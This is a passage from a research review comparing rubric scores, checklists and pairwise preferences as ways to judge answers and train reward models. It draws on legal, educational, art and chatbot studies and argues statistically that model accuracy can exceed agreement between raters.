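Solving these gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About two thirds of the lawyers' original preference for excellent answers, beyond the 50% expected by chance, is therefore associated with length. With equal lengths, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer about 57% of the time. These estimates are rough, as the 95% interval for the share left over after length runs from 6% to 57%.

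The 57% win rate is hardly better than the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the comparison is unfair to preferences. The follow-up didn't include rubric scoring, and longer rivals would probably have earned more rubric points for completeness too. The longer rivals may also have been better answers, since the model had room to cover more and a better legal memo may deal with more exceptions.

Differences by years of experience also cast doubt on the intended order. Lawyers with seven years of experience or less preferred the higher-level answer about 74% of the time, while those with 20 years or more did so 55.7% of the time. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have been less careful. But if they were less impressed by length and polish, then the lawyers best qualified to judge quality agreed least with how the benchmark defines it.

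All six qualities also rose and fell together in these answers, whereas real answers are often strong on some and weak on others. The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 on new answers with mixed levels of the qualities, and it still did better with preferences than with rubrics (58% against 45%), though lawyers didn't judge these answers.

JudgmentBench also doesn't show which format makes lawyers agree more about a particular answer, because they rarely judged the same one. Two or more lawyers scored the same answer with a rubric 206 times, with an agreement statistic of 0.442, but they compared the same pair only three times. EuroExec, where graders judged the same answers, found slightly closer agreement with checklists than with preferences. These findings are compatible, since a rubric can make judges agree more on an order that isn't the intended one.

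### Comparative judgement in schools

Researchers in education have argued about the same choice for decades. Yang and colleagues cite a 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby for the claim that rubrics make scoring more consistent and transparent by limiting what raters consider. The opposing tradition goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one alone. Alastair Pollitt developed this into comparative judgement, an assessment method in which examiners repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of student work. A statistical model similar to the Bradley-Terry model used for reward models then turns their choices into a scale.

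One advantage of comparing is that it removes differences in strictness. Suppose rater $i$ sees answer A as having quality $q_A$, plus a personal strictness or leniency $b_i$, plus a random error $e_{iA}$. When the rater compares A with B, $b_i$ cancels:

$$(q_A + b_i + e_{iA}) - (q_B + b_i + e_{iB}) = (q_A - q_B) + (e_{iA} - e_{iB})$$

Differences in taste don't cancel, because they change the gap that each rater sees between A and B.

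The cancellation also can't explain the results of JudgmentBench. Each lawyer scored all three levels of a task, so strictness didn't affect their order.

Supporters of comparative judgement often report very high reliability. Whitehouse and Pollitt, in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, report 0.97 for a set of geography essays. They used an adaptive version of the method, in which software pairs essays of similar quality based on earlier results.

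Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed with simulations that choosing pairs this way can inflate the reliability figure. The usual figure, scale separation reliability, estimates how much of the spread in the final scores reflects real differences:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\text{variance of the estimated scores} - \text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the estimated scores}}$$

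In the simulations, SSR could exceed 0.8 even when the choices were random. A plausible explanation is that an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck then faces other early winners. It wins about half of those comparisons, which seems to confirm its high position, whereas winning half against random opponents would have moved its score towards the middle. This spreads out the scores, so the variance in the formula grows even though the essays don't really differ.

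Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same effect with real English essays. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive comparison, 0.82 when examiners compared every essay in a subset with every other, and 0.70 in a separate study without adaptive pairing. But the scores from the study with the lowest reliability correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, so an exam board choosing by reliability would have picked a method that did slightly worse on that criterion.

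Kimbell (2022), writing from the side of the method's developers, accepts in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* that Bramley found a problem in the adaptive component. The problem doesn't affect JudgmentBench, where each lawyer compared all three pairs.

*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) describes a second estimate that researchers use. They split the judges into two groups, build a separate scale from each group's choices and check how well the scales match. This measures agreement between people more directly, because chance variation in one group's choices can't affect the other group's scale.

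Across 49 assessments, comparative judgement needed 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. A fair test should therefore compare it with the average of several rubric scores per piece, not with a single score.

### Ratings and rankings of the same chatbot answers

Comparisons and scores can also rank the same two answers differently. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the answers in pairs, with the option to call them equal. They combined three workers' judgements of each item, then checked whether the two methods produced the same ranking for each pair.

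| Verdicts from scores and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the formats disagree on about 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involve a tie. The formats produced opposite winners on only about one pair in seven. When the scores tied, the comparison group still picked a winner two thirds of the time. Similarly, Nvidia's raters often had a consistent preference between answers with equal helpfulness scores.

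The two groups would have disagreed on some tasks even if they had used the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's comparison with the verdict of the other three, counting a tie against a winner as half a match, and found an agreement rate of 62.7%. Counted the same way, the scores in the table agreed with the comparisons at about the same rate, 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). This suggests that much of the conflict was ordinary disagreement between people, not an effect of the format.

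The workers' explanations show that people sometimes look for different things. In one example, the comparison group chose a dense answer because the other was dull, while the scoring group penalized the dense answer for not following the instructions. In another, the scoring group preferred the denser answer and the comparison group cared more about accuracy. The difference goes in both directions, so neither format seems to favor one quality consistently. The groups also conflicted more often when the two answers were close in quality, as strong answers usually are.

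Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each new question, and crowdworkers judged the chosen answers against those of a stronger model. When the crowdworkers compared answers in pairs, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on scores, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When they scored answers one at a time, the two reward models raised the win rate by almost the same amount, 5 points for scores and 4.3 for comparisons. Whether comparisons appear to make better training data than scores therefore depends on which of the two crowdworkers use in the final test.

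### Comparing one quality at a time

Raters giving attribute scores judge separate qualities of one answer at a time, instead of comparing two whole answers as they do for overall preferences.

| | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **The whole answer** | Overall score | Overall preference |
| **Separate qualities** | Attribute ratings, checklists | A comparison on each quality |

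JudgmentBench compares the bottom-left cell of this table with the top-right cell, so we can't tell from it which of the two differences matters. The translation study by Freitag and colleagues varied only the first difference, and error marks produced closer agreement than overall scores.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied only the judging format. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures). They scored the paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, and also compared pairs of paintings on each quality, with ties allowed. Unlike in JudgmentBench and the Alpaca study, the same people judged the same items in both formats.

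Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgements into a ranking of the 50 paintings in a category, then measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the experts give the same ranking and 0 if their rankings have nothing in common. $W$ averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. With five experts, the average correlation between two experts' rankings is $(5W-1)/4$, which gives about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

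More data could explain some of the comparison format's advantage. Each expert judged a painting about 24 times on each quality in that format, but gave it only one score from 1 to 5 in the scoring format, which leaves many of the 50 paintings tied. But Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when both formats had the same number of judgements.

The researchers also made a rough check of validity. After discussion, the experts sorted paintings into high, medium and low tiers of overall quality. For sets of three paintings, one from each tier, the rankings from comparisons gave the right order 92% of the time and the rankings from scores 86%. The tiers are also expert opinions, so this is weaker evidence than an outside criterion would provide.

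If these results carry over from paintings to text, raters may do better with preferences because they see two answers side by side, not because they judge each answer as a whole. Raters could then compare answers on correctness or concision separately and still benefit. Yang and colleagues suggest something similar for legal work, with lawyers using a rubric to guide their comparisons instead of to assign scores.

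But comparisons can't show whether either answer is good enough. The winner may be excellent or just less bad, and rankings from separate categories have no common scale. Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings on which the experts' scores agreed closely as fixed points on the 1–5 scale, and placed the rest by comparison. The results of two statistical methods then differed by an average of 0.157 points, compared with 0.282 without the fixed points.

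## What reward-model accuracy shows when raters disagree

Part of the fourth premise is that a reward model trained on combined verdicts ranks answers more correctly. Researchers usually test this with accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives a higher score to the answer that people preferred. Each label is somebody's opinion, so any faults in the labels affect the measured accuracy.

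Suppose a model picks the truly better answer with probability $a$, the label names it with probability $c$, and the two make unrelated mistakes. The measured accuracy is then

$$ac + (1-a)(1-c)$$

A model that is right on 80% of pairs would score only 74% against labels that are right on 90%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, a 2021 paper, argues that accuracy against pooled human labels can be a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. In the formula above, the bound holds for any model that is right more than half the time. It fails when the model and the raters share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

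Accuracy also depends on which pairs the researchers count. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models only on pairs where people had named a clear winner. On general prompts, a proprietary model matched the human choice 74.2% of the time and a public one 59.6%. On mathematics, where raters have a clearer standard, the figures were 87.5% and 70.8%. Leaving out ties excludes many of the pairs in which both answers are strong. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models they trained on MultiPref were overconfident on pairs that divided raters, which accuracy doesn't reveal.

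### Whether agreement caps accuracy

Researchers often treat the rate at which people agree as the highest accuracy a model can reach. A recent example is Lv, Zhou and colleagues' *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). They collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by language models. Before anyone compared the reports, they removed those with evident errors or poor reasoning and kept the best two for each question, so these are mostly pairs of strong answers.

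Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree judged the pairs, three to a pair, and the majority decided the label. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.428), and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was highest for law (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348). The team's best model matched the majority on 65.68% of the test pairs. Lv and colleagues call 71.4% "a practical upper bound" and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limits.

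The opposite is true of single labels, because agreement between raters is a floor under the best possible accuracy. For one pair, let $p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers answer A. Two random raters agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The best a model can do is to name the more popular answer, which matches a random rater with probability $q = \max(p,\,1-p)$. The difference is

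$$q - \big[q^2+(1-q)^2\big] = (1-q)(2q-1) \ge 0$$

because $q$ lies between 0.5 and 1. The inequality holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average. If 80% of raters prefer A, for example, two raters agree 68% of the time, but a model that names A matches 80% of them.

How far the best accuracy exceeds agreement depends on how the disagreement is spread, so the formula doesn't determine it. The table shows two extreme patterns that both produce 71.4% agreement.

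| | Every pair splits raters 83 to 17 | 43% of pairs are unanimous, the rest split 50 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Three raters all agree | 57% | 57% |
| Best accuracy on one rater's label | 83% | 71% |
| Best accuracy on the majority of three | 92% | 71% |
| A fourth rater matches the majority of three | 78% | 71% |

The left column assumes the simple noise model from earlier, in which one answer is really better and each rater picks the wrong one on 17% of pairs. The right column assumes that every disputed pair is a coin toss, and 71.4% is an upper bound only under that assumption. All other patterns give a best accuracy between the two columns.

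Three raters per pair aren't enough to distinguish these patterns, because both would produce the same share of unanimous verdicts. OpenAI's summarization data suggests that some of the disagreement came from mistakes that cancel out. Its raters agreed 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three raised the rate to 77%. If all the disputed pairs had been coin tosses, the majority would have been as random as a single vote, and the rate would have stayed at 72%. OpenAI's researchers also reached about 95% agreement after discussing the comparisons, though people in a discussion may give way to each other.

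Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested the same idea with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, using the same probabilities, which depended on one variable, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at 0.35 because it always chose the likelier label and each annotator sometimes chose the other. The paper also cites an earlier review that found 20 real systems that exceed human agreement.

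In simulations by Richie and colleagues, the model's performance often exceeded the agreement between annotators even when the annotators had different thresholds, but not when the model had too little of the information they used. Low agreement still tended to go with low model performance (a correlation of 0.48), which may be why the idea that agreement sets a ceiling has lasted.

The research-report model therefore has more room to improve than its developers suggest. Its accuracy of 65.68% is at least 5 points, and perhaps 26 points, below the best possible. A fourth expert would probably match the majority more often than the model does. Measuring the model's accuracy on only the unanimous pairs would help show how much of its error is due to ambiguity.

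### Attribute scores and checklists as rewards

Reward models trained on decomposed judgements predate the current interest in checklists. In the Nvidia experiments, adding four narrower attributes to helpfulness slightly lowered accuracy on RewardBench. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, predicts scores for several qualities, and a small network then weights them according to the prompt, so conciseness can count for more in one request than in another.

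When Zhang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RubricBench, it picked the preferred answer 50.3% of the time. Two models trained on overall preferences, InternLM2-Reward and Tulu 3, scored 47.3% and 47.1%. The three-point gap is only weak evidence about attribute scores, because the three have different underlying models and all perform about as well as guessing on this deliberately difficult set.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) replaced fixed attributes with criteria specific to each prompt. Each criterion has a title, a description and a weight. A language model checks the answer against the list, and the weighted total is the reward for training another model. A language model also chooses the weights, so the method doesn't need humans to judge which criteria matter more.

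Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated checklists for 130,000 instructions. A language model graded answers against the checklists, and programs verified the items that code could check. The researchers ranked the answers by grade and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the rankings. The trained model improved on all three instruction-following benchmarks they used and kept its gains on two benchmarks of general conversation.

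The checklist scores matched human preferences about as well as many trained reward models did, so they weren't clearly more accurate, but a model learned more from them. One of the instruction-following benchmarks, InfoBench, also scores answers with yes/no questions, which favors a model trained on checklists.

### Splitting criteria until they separate good answers

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, address the problem of criteria that every strong answer meets with a method called recursive rubric decomposition:

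1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter removes criteria that repeat others, and criteria that favor answers from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over answers from a stronger one (GPT-4o).
4. The process stops once the filter has rejected 15 proposals.

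The average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. More criteria should reduce errors, but only under certain conditions. Suppose each of $n$ criteria favors the better answer by an average margin $\mu$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise on any two criteria has a correlation of $\rho$. With equal weights, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}\right)$$

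If $\rho$ is 0.2, five criteria are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, 20 are equivalent to 4.2, and no number is equivalent to more than 5. The formula also assumes that $\mu$ is positive. A criterion that favors the worse answer makes the verdict worse, even if all raters apply it identically.

Shen and colleagues give less weight to criteria whose scores rise and fall together. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the right answer with different lists of criteria. The JudgeBench pairs test correctness on difficult questions, and PPE contains 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

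| Criteria given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Recursive method, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Recursive method, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Criteria written from the prompt alone did worse than no criteria. Some may have favored the wrong answer, or both answers may have met every criterion, leaving the judge without a winner. Recursive decomposition did much better, but half of its sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is stronger than GPT-4o at reasoning. When GPT-4o wrote all the sample answers, accuracy on JudgeBench was 62.3%, so about 11 of the 17.7 points gained depended on Gemini's answers.

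Shen and colleagues suggest that a different model's answers expose the criteria-writer to other styles of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini solved some problems that GPT-4o couldn't, and the judge received those solutions through the criteria. The comparison didn't include a judge that read the same sample answers without criteria, which would help separate the two effects. The remaining gain of 6.7 points is a better estimate of what decomposition adds on these questions, but with 350 pairs it is uncertain by several points.

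The filter in step 3 also relies on a judgement about quality, that people prefer GPT-4o's answers to Llama's. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal. In such cases, using the filter means taking one side in a dispute about values, as the rival view predicts.

The researchers then used the criteria to train two small models. The same judge, GPT-OSS-120B, provided the reward in every condition, so differences in scores aren't due to a stronger judge. The scores below are from BiGGen Bench, a set of varied open-ended tasks.

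| Source of the reward | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.9% | 67.0% |
| Overall preference | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| Criteria written in one step | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| Recursive method, adjusted weights | 82.8% | 71.1% |

The criteria written in one step were barely better than an overall preference, and they lowered Llama's safety score from 70.1% to 61.0%. The recursive method gained more than four points on both models without lowering safety. However, GPT-4o wrote the criteria, so these conditions had help from a second model that the overall preference lacked. BiGGen Bench and HealthBench-Hard also grade each answer against criteria for the task. On HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark, Qwen3-4B gained 12.5 points for completeness but only 5.5 for accuracy. Neither benchmark measures whether people would prefer the new answers overall.

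### One judge with different checklists

RubricBench isolates the effect of decomposition better because Zhang and colleagues kept the judge fixed and changed only the checklist. This table shows four of the seven judges.

| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
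| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Three of these judges gained only two or three points from writing their own checklists, which split the question into parts without adding information. They gained another 22 to 28 points from a human-written checklist. DeepSeek was the weakest of the four without a checklist and the strongest with a human-written one, so the checklist's content mattered more than the judge's strength.

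More criteria helped only when people had written them. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy rose from 75.4% with two human criteria to 85.3% with eight. Sampling more machine-written checklists made almost no difference. In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts every SQL query into one for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human checklist requires the answer to state that handling every case is unrealistic. The model's checklist instead requires particular programming tools, so it rewards an answer that falsely claims to cover everything and penalizes an honest one.

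Accuracy levelled off at about 85% even with human checklists. Some of the remaining errors probably come from disputed labels, since the pairs come from existing preference datasets. Others come from how the judges use the checklists. On a question about drinking water, for example, both answers met every criterion, so the judge chose a winner using a consideration that wasn't on the list. When strong answers tie like this, the verdict depends on an unwritten overall preference.

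Decomposition can also make judges agree more without making them more accurate. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade answers from 16 models, including the judges, on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. With overall scores, two judges agreed on the rank of as few as 7 models. With yes/no criteria, every pair agreed on at least 14, and after the criteria were filtered, all three judges produced the same ranking. But the filter removed criteria that the two top-scoring models failed and the bottom one passed, and it used the same 16 models and three judges. The filter therefore favored criteria that confirmed the existing ranking, and the study has no human preferences to check that ranking against.

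### Criteria learned from expert preferences

Lv and colleagues combined the two formats by using overall preferences to teach a model which criteria to write. For each question, the model writes a list of weighted criteria, and a judge scores both reports on each one. The total for report $r$ is

$$S(r) = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $v_k$ is the report's score on it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The criteria-writer receives +1 if the report that the experts preferred gets the higher total and −1 if it doesn't. Smaller rewards encourage sensible criteria in the right format. The experts never state their criteria or weights, and the model has to infer both from their choices.

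The table gives accuracy on the held-out expert preferences. A fixed set of general criteria written by people scored 48.8%, no better than guessing.

| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overall score for each report | 60.3% | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| A direct choice between the reports | 59.9% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Criteria for each question, without training | 60.8% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
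| Criteria after training to imitate GPT-5's | | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Criteria after training on expert preferences | | 65.2% | 65.7% |

For GPT-5, decomposition added half a point over the overall scores, well within the sampling error for a test set of about 570 pairs. It added more for the small models, but some of their gain may come from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that applied the criteria they wrote during training. Training on expert preferences gave the biggest improvement, about six points more than imitating GPT-5.

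This is good evidence that human preferences contain information that a strong model's own criteria lack. It is weaker evidence for decomposition, because the comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences to give each report a single score. Such a model might also have reached 65%.

The learned criteria did help train a system that writes research reports. On DeepResearch Bench, where language models grade the reports, the system scored 41.8 before this training, 43.4 after training with GPT-5's criteria, and 49.3 after training with the learned criteria. A list of criteria may be a better training signal than a single score even if both pick the preferred report equally often, as Viswanathan and colleagues also found.

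### Agreed and disputed pairs in the training data

If a rubric helps by raising agreement, reward models should learn best from the pairs on which raters agree most. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with OpenAI's summarization data, in which some comparisons have many votes. On one pair of summaries, all 22 raters chose the same one, while on another the vote split 11 to 11.

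The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced mixture and a random sample. They trained a copy of the same 13-billion-parameter model on each set and tested each copy on 1,267 other comparisons. The mixture produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set by far the least accurate.

They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations (Kendall's tau) for the most accurate version of each model.

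| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on the pairs raters agreed on most was best at recognizing factual consistency, but the model trained on a mixture of agreement levels was better for coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor explain that people agree when one summary is plainly worse, so a model trained only on those pairs learns to spot obvious faults. Pairs with some disagreement are more likely to differ in subtler ways. A developer who filters out all disagreement could lose the examples most useful for ranking strong answers.

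The near-random results for the low-agreement set show the opposite risk. If raters split almost evenly, the majority label is close to random, and the model learns noise. This is consistent with Nvidia's finding that removing the most disputed tenth of its pairs improved accuracy. The study with the low-agreement set covers only summaries. Its random sample was close in composition to the mixture, so the difference between those two rows may be partly chance. The random test set also resembles the mixture more than it does either extreme.

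An experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closest to testing whether guidance for human raters improves a reward model. The same people labelled three similar sets of answer pairs, and the researchers used each set to improve the same starting model. For the first set, the raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also saw guidelines and a list of desired attributes that a language model had written for the task. For the third, they followed the full procedure, which let them use search engines and strong language models.

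All three sets improved the model. The guidelines and attributes raised its score by 1.1 points, more than the plain labels did, and the full procedure raised it by 3.2. Models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the guidelines' advantage over plain labels could be very small. The larger gain came from tools that helped raters check facts.
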